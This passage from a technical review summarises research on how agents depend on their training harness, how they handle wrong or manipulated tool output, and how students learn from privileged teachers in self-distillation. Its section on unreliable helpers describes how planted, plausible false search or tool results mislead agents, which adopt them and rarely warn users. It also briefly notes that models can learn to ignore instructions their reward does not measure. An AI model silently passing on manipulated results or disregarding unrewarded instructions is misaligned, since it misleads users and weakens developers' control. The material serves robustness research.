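The results by task type favour the second explanation for much of the gap. The larger model trained with GRPO in the plain harness solved none of the tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, even when tested in the rich harness. It solved 86.0% of them after training in the rich harness. These tasks account for almost 10 points of the 22.5-point gap. Similarly, the smaller model trained with GiGPO in the plain harness solved none of the tasks that involve putting two objects away, whichever harness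 it was tested in, but solved 61.8% of them after training in the rich one. These tasks account for about 9 points of its 14.5-point gap.

Training in the plain harness also destroyed the model's existing ability to do the lamp tasks, 18.3% of which it had solved before training. The rich harness seems to have made success common enough during training for the agent to learn from it, as the action mask did on Huang and Ontañón's larger maps. The rich harness also helped agents apply what they learned to other tasks. After training with GiGPO on two-object tasks alone, the larger model solved 28.8% of all tasks in the plain harness and 73.4% in the rich one.

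A short period of extra training made up part of the shortfall. Kim and colleagues trained the smaller model's plain-harness agents in the rich harness for another 100 steps, a fifth of the original training. The GiGPO agent rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for training in the rich harness from the start. The GRPO agent rose from 59.6% to 63.3%, compared with 69.7%. Moving to the middle harness closed only about a sixth of the gap with either method. The retrained agents still scored lower than agents trained in the new harness from the start, even though they had trained for longer in total.

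These experiments fill three of the four cells described in the first section. None, including those in the appendix, trains an agent in the rich harness and tests it in the plain one, so the removal drop and the dependence cost of the rich harness are unknown. Agents trained with a list of working tools might perform very badly without it, or might still beat agents that never had it, as the masked agents did on the larger maps. The shortfalls in the table measure how much performance a developer loses by introducing a helper late, not by removing one.

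### The same tools in a new format

Kim and colleagues then kept each agent in its own harness and changed the tool format. A mild change renamed every tool and its parameters. A stronger one also merged the 13 tools into five, which produced the longer of the two drawer calls above. The table shows the larger model's results.

| Training | Harness | Original format | Renamed tools | Merged tools |
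|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO | Plain | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GiGPO | Plain | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

The GRPO agent from the plain harness handled the new names, but it solved only 2.7% of tasks with the merged tools, while the untrained model solved 13.5%. A model trained in the merged format would presumably have scored far above 13.5%, so the full loss from depending on the plain harness is probably much larger than this 10.8-point difference. Falling so far below the untrained model was not typical. The smaller GRPO agent matched its untrained version, and both GiGPO agents from the plain harness scored well above theirs.

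The larger model's GiGPO agents failed in different ways. With the merged tools, 81.2% of the plain-harness agent's calls had an invalid format. It often invented plausible names that belonged to neither format, such as GoToDiningTable, instead of repeating the calls it had learned. The rich-harness agent wrote 95.7% of its calls in a valid format, but about a third of those were impossible at the time, such as taking something from a closed drawer.

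Training in the rich harness appears to make agents more robust, but those agents were also tested in it, with detailed descriptions of the merged tools. These descriptions help even an untrained model, which scored 35.8% with them and 13.5% without. Kim and colleagues did not test the plain-harness agents on the merged tools with the rich descriptions, so in ALFWorld it is hard to separate the effect of training from the effect of the descriptions.

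Their second experiment, a cleaner comparison, used the smaller model in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The two harnesses had identical tool descriptions, and the richer one only added a line showing which product options the agent had selected. After training, Kim and colleagues split a general clicking tool into five specialised ones. The GiGPO agent from the plainer harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5%, while the one from the richer harness fell from 65.3% to 61.9%. With GRPO, the two agents ended much closer together, at 43.4% and 48.7%. One extra line in the test could hardly explain the larger gap between the GiGPO agents, so what the agent learned in training probably matters too.

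### A better harness or a fitted one

An agent often scores highest in the harness it trained in. This may be because training fitted the agent to that harness, or because the harness is better for the task. The model's scores in the same harnesses before training help to distinguish these explanations.

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight model on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating help-desk tickets. They first fine-tuned it on a stronger model's successful runs, then used reinforcement learning. They trained one version only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness, and another on the same tasks in ZeroClaw and two more elaborate harnesses, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on one benchmark.

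| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

The model trained in ZeroClaw scores 29.2 points higher there than in Codex. But the untrained model already had a gap of 20.3 points. ZeroClaw made it easy to add the benchmark's own tools, whereas in OpenClaw and Codex the model had to learn about them from separate documents. To estimate the effect of fitting, subtract the gain from training in the unfamiliar harness from the gain in the familiar one:

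(46.0 − 32.5) − (16.8 − 12.2) = 13.5 − 4.6 = 8.9 points

Even this may overstate how closely the model is fitted to ZeroClaw. Training in ZeroClaw raised scores by similar proportions in both harnesses, 42% in ZeroClaw and 38% in Codex. Because the starting scores were so different, whether the model looks fitted depends largely on whether gains are measured in points or as percentages of the starting score.

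The table gives firmer evidence that practice in a harness helps. Adding Codex and OpenClaw to the training raised the score in Codex by a further 15.7 points without lowering the score in ZeroClaw. The model trained only in ZeroClaw had lacked practice in Codex, but it was no worse there than before training.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger coding model, which has 80 billion weights but uses only 3 billion at a time. Its training material included recorded runs from several harnesses. Performance in a harness kept improving as the amount of training text from that harness increased, but models trained on runs from one harness did not transfer strongly to others. Training on runs from OpenHands, which is highly specialised for software engineering, transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while training on runs from SWE-agent transferred moderately well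 to OpenHands.

That asymmetry probably arises because some of what a model learns in a specialised harness, such as reliance on a particular editing tool, has no use elsewhere. It is hard to explain by one harness being better than the other, because if SWE-agent were just harder to work in, models from both sources would score lower there. Qwen Team describes this as a trade-off between specialisation and generality, and trained the model on runs from six scaffolds, including Claude Code and Qwen Code.

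### Training across many harnesses

Varying the harness during training should discourage an agent from relying on the details of any one harness, much as dropout keeps units from relying on each other. With three versions of each of five parts, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. Bai and colleagues chose 18 of these for training so that every version of a part appeared six times and every pair of versions from two different parts appeared together exactly twice. Eighteen is the smallest number of harnesses for which all such pairs can appear equally often. Any two parts have nine pairs of versions, so the number must be a multiple of nine, and a theorem about such designs shows that it must be at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11.

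They trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights on 13,500 office and coding tasks. Each task appeared in two similar harnesses from the set. They then tested the models in 18 new combinations of the same parts and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which was not used in training. The table shows average scores across three benchmarks for models trained with GRPO.

| Training | 4 billion, new combinations | 4 billion, Claude Code | 30 billion, new combinations | 30 billion, Claude Code |
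|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 24.5 | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| Standard harness only | 31.1 | 28.6 | 39.1 | 35.4 |
| 18 harnesses | 40.9 | 37.2 | 44.4 | 41.2 |

The larger model's results on one benchmark show that the standard-harness agent had come to depend on its harness. It scored 59.8 in the standard harness and 48.1 in the new combinations, a loss of 11.7 points. The agent trained in 18 harnesses scored 59.6 and 58.6, a loss of 1.0, so the new combinations were not much harder, at least for an agent that had used their parts before. In the standard harness, the agent trained in 18 harnesses scored only 0.2 points lower than the standard-harness agent.

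However, the standard harness was unusually poor for training. Bai and colleagues also trained the smaller model in three other single harnesses, chosen only for being very different from one another, and all three produced better models than the standard one. The best of these models scored 35.8 in the new combinations and 36.1 in Claude Code, respectively 5.1 and 1.1 points behind the 18-harness model. Its harness had renamed tools and decoys, extra details around each output, a short history and compulsory planning. Training in one awkward harness may therefore give much of the benefit of training in many, though this is a single comparison.

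Which harnesses the model trained in mattered more than how many. On one benchmark, the smaller model scored 37.3 in new combinations of parts after training in the standard harness. It scored 48.8 after training in three harnesses that together covered every version of every part. Training in the 18 chosen harnesses raised the score to 52.8, but training in a random 18 gave only 47.9. Training in all 243 for the same number of steps did worse than training in the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses.

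Developers of larger models have adopted similar methods. KwaiKAT Team rewrites tool names, argument formats and prompts in its training data, and uses harnesses ranging from a very simple one to Claude Code and Codex. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a family of models with up to a trillion weights, argues against training in production harnesses because their prompts contain many instructions that don't affect whether the agent completes the task. The reward doesn't measure compliance with those instructions, so the model can learn to ignore them. Xiaomi instead builds many small harnesses from the same minimal loop, with parts that developers can recombine freely.

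Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report much less encouraging results in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, then trained it further on recorded attempts at 183 programming tasks in four harnesses. They tested two ways of calculating each attempt's advantage in GRPO. One compares the attempt only with others at the same task in the same harness, while the other compares it with attempts at that task in all four harnesses.

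Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds in harness A and fails in harness B. The first method gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. The second encourages what the model did in A and discourages what it did in B. This lets the model learn from more of the data, but it may also teach habits that suit only A. In the recordings, the first method gave 55.1% of attempts an advantage of zero, and the second gave none.

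The choice made little difference. Averaged over the four training harnesses, the first method raised the share of solved tasks by 0.48 percentage points and the second by 0.77. In a fifth, minimal harness that the model had not trained in, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. All four changes are small enough to be due to chance. The average score varied far more between harnesses, from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands. The harness also had a far greater effect than training on how often the model searched, edited or ran tests.

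Le and colleagues conclude that an agent can remain heavily dependent on its harness after training in several. In this report's terms, the differences in its scores between harnesses show that some harnesses are better for this model, not that training fitted the model to them. The model solved fewer than 6% of the tasks on average before this training, and no version reached 7%. Reinforcement learning barely changed its performance in any harness, so there was little improvement that could have transferred. The experiment also had no model trained in only one harness, so it cannot show whether training in several helped. Bai and colleagues included such a model, used many more tasks and collected fresh attempts throughout training, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

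Training in a variety of harnesses can be a disadvantage when the harness used after training is fixed and known in advance. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-S*, trained models of 4 billion and 9 billion weights in a base harness, either alone or alongside other harnesses, and tested them only in the base harness. This comes close to a removal test with the proper control. The table shows the smaller model's average success rate on three benchmarks, which cover app use, database use and programming.

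| Training with GRPO | AppWorld (apps) | DBBench (databases) | SWE-Gym (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base harness only | 49.0 | 64.0 | 22.5 |
| Base harness and Claude Code | 46.7 | 62.8 | 23.3 |
| Base harness and four variants of it | 47.8 | 61.9 | 24.4 |

Training partly in Claude Code changed scores slightly, lowering them by 2.3 and 1.2 points on two benchmarks and raising them by 0.8 points on the third. The larger model's scores moved in the same directions, and adding four variants of the base harness gave a similar pattern.

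Zhang and colleagues get better results by using other harnesses only when all the model's attempts at a task in the base harness fail. They create a pool of variants, each edited to correct particular kinds of failure. When the model fails during training, it restarts the task in several of these variants, and training uses those attempts instead. If some succeed, GRPO has a difference in reward to learn from. When tested in the base harness, the resulting models outperformed those trained with ordinary GRPO on all three benchmarks at both sizes. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts. In a control experiment, the smaller model retried failed tasks in the base harness instead of the variants, which raised its AppWorld score from 49.0 to 51.9.

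### Stronger models and shrinking harnesses

Most of these experiments used small models. In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, tested stronger ones. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the harnesses their developers make, and compared them with the same models in general-purpose scaffolds. Neither specialised harness gave a significant gain. METR also repeated the comparison on many random redraws of the results, a method called the bootstrap. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of these samples and Codex in 14.5%.

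If training had fitted these models tightly to their developers' harnesses, they should have performed clearly better in them. But the comparison covers only two models, both since replaced by newer ones, and it could have missed a real difference. METR also had no control over the training. The models may have adapted easily to an unfamiliar harness because they were strong enough to follow its instructions, or because they had been trained in many harnesses. Poor design in a developer's harness could also have cancelled out the benefit of training in it.

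Harnesses can still matter to strong models. In ALFWorld, GPT-5 Mini, which Kim and colleagues did not train, solved 28.1% of tasks in the plain harness and 68.3% in the rich one. That 40-point gain comes from a single run, but it was larger than the gain either small model got from the rich harness before training. The rich harness gave the model facts about the simulated house that it would otherwise have had to discover. General scaffolds and developers' own harnesses may differ much less in the information they provide.

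Harness parts that make up for a model's weakness can become unnecessary as models improve. In a 2026 post on harness design, Anthropic's engineers reported deleting parts of a harness as newer models stopped needing them. Such deletions show that the new model performs almost as well without the part. They do not show whether an older model had adapted to it, because the developers changed the model as well as the harness.

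Zhang and colleagues observed a similar change within a single training run. They held several edited harnesses fixed and compared each with the base harness as the model learned. An edit that helped early in training could become harmful later, and the ranking of the edits could reverse. Most edits also fixed some failures while causing new ones. Keeping every part that once helped may therefore worsen the current model's performance.

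Ordinary test scores can still understate the value of a part of the harness. In ALFWorld, the larger GiGPO agent trained and tested in the plain harness solved 81.0% of tasks, 5.9 points fewer than its counterpart in the rich harness. After the tools were merged, the difference between the two agents was 36.4 points, so the rich harness's list of working tools, full descriptions and reminder may be more worth the effort of producing than the first scores suggest.

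## When the helper gives wrong or manipulated output

A helper that stays in place after training can still mislead the model. A search index may be out of date, a program may have a bug, or somebody may have tampered with a document. The damage depends partly on whether the model checks what it receives, and training with a reliable helper does not reward checking.

### Why a reliable helper breeds trust

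Suppose a model earns reward only for correct final answers, and its helper is right a fraction q of the time. The model can use the helper's output as it stands, or check it first by working out a rough answer of its own. When the output is wrong, checking rescues the answer with probability r. When the output is right, checking leads the model to reject it and answer wrongly with probability d. Checking therefore changes the average reward by

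(1 − q) × r − q × d

If the helper was always right in training, q is 1 and the change is −d. Checking then never increases reward, and it reduces reward whenever the model rejects a good output. With invented values of r = 0.5 and d = 0.02, checking loses 1.5 percentage points when the helper is right 99% of the time, but gains 3.2 when it is right 90%. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) makes the similar formal point that the best policy with unreliable tools may differ substantially from the best policy with reliable ones.

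*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives a rough idea of how consistent a pattern must be before a model relies on it, although it studies when agents call a tool, not whether they believe its output. Agents trained with reinforcement learning learned to call a tool in response to superficial cues in the prompt, whether or not the task needed it. The habit grew stronger as cue and task appeared together more often, and largely disappeared when the correlation fell below about 80%. If trust in a tool's output forms the same way, a few errors in training may not prevent it.

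### Random errors, systematic errors and manipulation

A random error affects only some calls, so calling the helper again often fixes it. A systematic error, such as an outdated database entry, comes back every time. Someone manipulating the output chooses it to get a particular answer or action from the model, and can make it both persistent and plausible.

How persistently the helper gives wrong output matters a great deal. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model questions that require several searches, and changed only what the search tool returned. They scored answers out of 100 by word overlap with the right answer.

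| Search results | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct | 44.8 |
| None | 22.3 |
| Misleading at first, then correct | 39.1 |
| Always from related but unhelpful pages | 9.5 |
| Always from the wrong pages | 4.7 |

One misleading search result lowered the model's score by only 5.7 points, because later searches could correct for it. When every result was misleading, the model did much worse than it did with no results.

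Models are also more likely to adopt a false answer when it is plausible. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 models on factual questions and altered only the part of each search result that contained the answer. When the false answer was easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models adopted it in 68.0% of runs. They adopted a made-up name or an implausible number in 36.9%, and an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor, in 12.6%. A test that injects only random nonsense will therefore underestimate how often someone who chooses the errors could mislead a model.

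### Wrong output compared with no output

An agent usually notices when a tool is missing, but a wrong value can look like any other result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced one fault per trial while six models did tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The table shows how often the agent treated the tool's result as a problem, and how often the task ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run.

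| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same end state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Tool timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool missing | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Wrong value returned | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Two runs without faults reached the same end state only 63.3% of the time, so only the missing tool clearly did harm by this measure. But the end state covers only what the agent did to files and accounts, not what it told the user. An agent can read a false balance and report it to the user while leaving every account correct.

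Zhang and colleagues scored the answers themselves, with every result misleading, and found the opposite order.

| Model and task | Tool correct | No tool results | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions needing several searches | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 7B, fact checking | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 7B, school mathematics with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Removing the search results lowered GPT-4o's score by 13.1 points, and corrupting them lowered it by 63.0. A small drop when the helper is removed therefore does not guarantee a small drop when the helper is wrong.

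Misplaced trust may not explain all of that loss. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may often have run out of steps while still searching. The fact-checking task has only a few possible verdicts, and 11% is worse than guessing, so many runs probably ended without a usable verdict.

### Errors that agents notice and pass on

Adopting a tool's answer is reasonable if the model has no other source. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted how often models adopted a false result on questions they had answered correctly without the tool. The table shows averages over the 14 models for the more plausible kind of error for each tool.

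| Tool | False result adopted | Adopted despite a correct answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summary by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four GPT models could solve 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems alone, but they adopted the interpreter's false number on about half or more of the problems they could solve. Results were similar in smaller samples of search questions, where GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave up a correct answer in 33% to 40% of cases.

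The model had often detected the conflict. Two Qwen models have fully visible reasoning, which included mention of a problem in 88% and 96% of the runs where they then adopted a false number from the interpreter. In most of those runs, the reasoning also contained the correct value. Yet across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false result included a warning to the user.

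Six models adopted 40.2% of false numbers when they came from the interpreter, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. This fits the idea that models have learned to trust output more when it comes from a tool, although the two conditions also differed in whether the model could call a tool.

None of these experiments controlled how the models were trained. They show that current models trust their tools too much, but not that training with reliable tools caused it. Testing that would require comparing models trained with reliable helpers to models trained with faulty ones.

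### Training with false documents

Early work on retrieval dealt mostly with irrelevant passages. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Yoran and colleagues thought models were sensitive to such passages because their training data lacked retrieved text. They fine-tuned models on a mix of useful and distracting passages, which made the models more robust on five question-answering datasets.

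False passages are a harder problem because they offer a wrong answer. *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on questions that each came with five retrieved documents. It replaced some documents with vague, irrelevant or false ones, and trained the models both to answer the question anyway and to label each document as helpful or defective. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for a Llama model.

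| Fine-tuning | Documents as retrieved | 40% replaced by false ones | All false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 32.8 | 9.0 |
| Answering from unaltered documents, and labelling defects | 49.7 | 41.3 | 22.7 |
| Answering from altered documents only | 42.7 | 39.9 | 30.3 |
| Answering from altered documents, and labelling defects | 48.4 | 44.2 | 33.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 26.5% without any documents. When given false documents, it scored well below that before fine-tuning and above it after the full training.

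The second and fourth rows differ only in the documents the model learned to answer from, so they come closest to a comparison of clean and faulty helpers. Training on altered documents raised the score by 11.1 points when every document was false and lowered it by 1.3 points when none had been replaced. The drop was much larger without the labelling task. On unaltered documents, the model in the third row scored 7 points lower than the one in the second row, perhaps because it had learned to discount documents without learning which ones to discount. A Qwen model showed the same pattern, with a loss of 4 points.

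The gains may be smaller with other kinds of falsehood. Tu and colleagues used a language model to write the false documents by one fixed procedure, so the trained models may have learned to recognise the style of those documents. Someone manipulating a document store could use a different procedure. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) also reports that factual errors affect performance more than irrelevant text does, and argues that developers need to calibrate both the kind and the amount of noise in training.

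### Training agents with faulty tools

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, added noise to user requests and tool results during reinforcement learning. Some requests became ambiguous or contradictory, and some tool results became error messages, truncated text or misleading information. The model made 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them with noise. Training increased the noise whenever the gap in success rate between clean and noisy attempts fell below five points.

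The method calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. If it pooled them, training would discourage much of what the model did in noisy attempts simply because those attempts were harder. One of the methods that Le and colleagues tested similarly calculates advantages separately for each harness.

The table shows the average success rate of an 8-billion-weight model on simulated food-delivery tasks.

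| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| RL without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| RL with noise in up to half the attempts | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| RL with noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |

Mixed training raised the score on the noisy test by 5.5 points without lowering the score on the clean test. Adding noise to every attempt removed most of training's benefit on both tests. The result does not isolate trust in tools, because the noise also affected user requests and an agent can handle an error message without doubting anything.

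Agents trained only with announced errors learn a different skill. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), up to 10% of tool calls during training returned a message that the tool was unavailable. When later tested with working tools, agents trained with low error rates did about as well as those trained with none, but agents trained with high rates did noticeably worse. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) compares agents trained with and without varied disturbances on tasks with temporary tool errors. Varied training reduced failures from 808 to 702. Failures in which the agent made no further call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. The agents had mostly learned to try again, which helps after a timeout but not when a tool returns a false result that looks normal.

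### What errors in an action mask cost

An action mask can waste a move by wrongly allowing an impossible action, or wrongly forbid a possible one and so stop the agent from taking it, however strongly its policy favours it. Wrongly allowing an action during training may also do lasting harm. For example, if the mask allows "descend" in corridors, where it is useless, training there can make the agent less likely to descend when it later reaches a staircase.

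Zabounidis and colleagues measured this suppression in agents trained without a mask. In a large exploration game with 43 actions, the probability of choosing "descend" on a staircase started at about 2.3%, fell below 0.01% within 50 million steps, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million steps. They did not train agents with a partly wrong mask, so it is unknown how quickly occasional errors would cause the same problem.

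After training, the best agent scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with a mask it predicted itself, slightly below the 43.9 scored by an agent that never had a mask. The predictions were about 99% accurate, but the agent had to judge 43 actions at every step, so it could still make a mistake every two or three steps.

The score also depends on which mistakes the predictor makes. The score of 43.2 came from a predictor whose training gave most weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour. With a standard method that gives most weight to cases that are hard for the predictor, the score was only 21.2. An error about an action the agent would never choose does no harm, so a mask's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much its errors lower the score.

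### The price of doubt

A model that doubts its helper will sometimes reject good output. Yang and colleagues measured this by adding instructions to the prompts of six models. Telling the models to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced the adoption of false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to investigate conflicts with further tool calls reduced adoption only to 70.0% but did not lower accuracy. In Kraishan's trials, a similar instruction to check every result did not help two Claude models notice wrong values.

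Yang and colleagues also tried to train models to resist false results. They fine-tuned models on successful runs, including some in which the model had resisted a false result. In preference training, the models compared two responses to the same false result and learned to favour the one that resisted it. In reinforcement learning, the models earned reward for correct answers whether the search results were true or false. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with correct results, then how often the models adopted false ones.

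| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | Preference training | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 78.6 | 91.1 / 78.4 | 92.1 / 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5 / 68.8 | 85.6 / 78.6 | 93.8 / 67.4 | 94.7 / 71.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5 / 67.2 | 91.9 / 71.6 | 95.2 / 66.1 | 95.5 / 68.1 |

The largest reduction in adoption was 4.7 points, for Qwen after preference training, which also lowered accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points. Even if every avoided adoption became a correct answer, overall accuracy would rise only if more than 1.7 / (1.7 + 4.7), or 27%, of search results were false, and few developers would keep a search tool that unreliable. The training makes more sense where a false answer does much more harm than a missing one.

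These results are much weaker than those of Tu and colleagues, probably in part because the false answer appeared in every search. A model that did not already know the right answer had no way to find it. In reinforcement learning, all its attempts at such a question would fail, and it would learn nothing from them.

Zhang and colleagues found the same limit with a filter that accepted a search result only if repeated searches agreed. At high levels of corruption, the filter rejected nearly all the misleading results for the Qwen model, but the model's answers improved only a little because it then had to rely on memory. A Llama model, which scored only 2.9 without search results, did worse with the filter. Rejecting a helper's output is useful only if the model can do something else instead, so a model that never learned to work alone is also poorly equipped to handle a helper that is wrong.

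## Distillation from a teacher that sees more than the student

In distillation, the developer plans from the start to use the student without its teacher. This becomes difficult when the teacher acts on privileged information, which is available to the teacher or during training but not when the model is used. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces the theory of learning from such information to Vapnik and Vashist in 2009. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) credits Lopez-Paz and colleagues with combining it with distillation in 2016.

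### How a model can teach itself

A privileged teacher need not be a stronger model. In on-policy self-distillation, student and teacher are copies of one language model, and only the teacher receives a worked solution. One round of training on a mathematics problem goes as follows:

1. The student receives the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher receives the problem, the solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing. At each position in the attempt, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
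3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same positions.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the two sets closer together. In the original version, the teacher's weights never change.

After training, the student receives only the problem. The solution is therefore the helper, and it acts on the learning signal.

The usual measure of the difference between teacher and student is the forward KL divergence. If the teacher gives token a the probability q(a) and the student gives it p(a), then

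KL(q ‖ p) = sum over all tokens of q(a) × ln[q(a) / p(a)]

Suppose the next word can only be "so" or "wait". The teacher's input includes the solution, which shows that the attempt is on the right track, so the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.8 and "wait" 0.2, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.19. A training step moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is +0.3 for "so" and −0.3 for "wait".

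The method is appealing because it corrects every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for a whole attempt. Robert and Qader report that the original version matched or exceeded GRPO on mathematics using one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

### What the student cannot copy

The teacher's probabilities depend on the solution, and the student's cannot. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove what the best possible student does in this position. Let z be everything the student can see at some point, namely the problem and the attempt so far, and let r be the hidden information. The teacher's probabilities are q(a | z, r). The student has to use a single set, p(a | z), for every r that is compatible with z. Write E for the average over those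 possibilities, and q̄(a) = E[q(a | z, r)] for the teacher's average probability. The student's average loss is then

E[sum of q(a | z, r) × ln q(a | z, r)] − sum of q̄(a) × ln p(a | z)

Training cannot change the first term, which doesn't contain p. The second is smallest when p equals q̄, so the best student matches the teacher averaged over the hidden contexts. Putting q̄ in place of p gives the loss that remains:

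E[KL(q ‖ q̄)] = I(A; R | Z = z)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the teacher's action A and the hidden information R. It measures how much someone who already knows z would learn about R by watching the teacher act. It is zero only if the action reveals nothing more about R, either because the teacher would act the same way whatever R is or because z already determines R. Weihs and colleagues described this imitation gap in 2021 for agents that learn from an expert that observes more than they do.

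In an invented example, a fair coin lies under a cup. An agent earns 1 point for calling the coin correctly, and it may lift the cup first. The teacher has a note with the result, so it calls at once and is always right. It calls heads half the time and tails half the time, and it never lifts the cup. A student without the note therefore imitates the teacher best by calling heads or tails with probability 0.5 each. Its loss is ln(1 / 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever way the coin landed, and further training cannot reduce it.

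The student could close the gap with the teacher by lifting the cup to see the coin. But the teacher gives that action no probability, so training makes the student less likely to take it. An agent trained on reward alone could learn to look, and would then be right every time. The distilled student would be right half the time, so depending on the teacher lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points.

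Averaging can make the student less accurate than always guessing the most likely outcome. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the student learns to call heads 90% of the time and is right in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), while always calling heads would be right in 90%.

Unlike the coin, the hidden solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so a capable enough student could work it out, as Hossain and colleagues point out. The size of the gap therefore depends on the student's ability as well as on what the developer hides. Their proof covers only the plain forward KL, whereas the programs in use usually cap each token's contribution, and some use a different divergence.

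### Where the teacher's advantage lies

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the solution helps at different points in a student's attempt. They cut off attempts after 10% to 90% of their length and had the same model finish them with various kinds of extra information. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer, for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights.

| Extra information | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Successful attempts, 1.7B |
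|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student's position) | 37% | 50% | 95% |
| Worked solution | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 37% | 91% |

The solution raised the smaller model's success by 40 points on attempts that had originally failed, but by only 4 points on those that had succeeded. The teacher's extra information therefore matters most where the student is going wrong, and the student has no access to the information that leads the teacher to prefer a different continuation.

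In ordinary self-distillation, about 70% of the attempts used never reached a correct answer. This method improved average scores on three mathematics competitions by 3.05 points for a 1.7B model, 1.98 for a 4B model and 0.14 for an 8B model. Hossain and colleagues then trained only on attempts that had reached the correct answer, and usually gave the teacher one of the student's unsuccessful attempts instead of the solution. The gains were 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points, respectively.

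The student's uncertainty also roughly matched the theory. Averaging several confident teachers gives a distribution at least as spread out as the teachers' own. The smaller student's entropy, which measures this spread, reached 0.70 with the ordinary method and 0.49 with the selected attempts.

Selecting correct attempts also excluded unfinished ones. In the ordinary method, 62% of the smaller model's attempts ran out of space before giving an answer, so they didn't show how to finish a solution. Part of the improvement may come from training on complete answers. The new method also had to generate eight attempts per problem, and the larger models had only one training run each.

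### Students that stop reconsidering

The coin example implies that students will lose habits the teacher doesn't need. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, report something close to this in models that write long reasoning before they answer. They trained five such models with full solutions and tested them on 90 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each. Scores fell for all five models, most for Qwen3-1.7B (from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%) and least for OLMo-7B-Think (from 61.2% to 60.4%).

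The model before training is a good control here, though it usually isn't. Without the solution, a teacher with the same weights, prompt and settings makes the same predictions as the student, so the loss is zero and training changes nothing. The drop of 0.8 to 6.4 points after training is therefore due to dependence on the solution.

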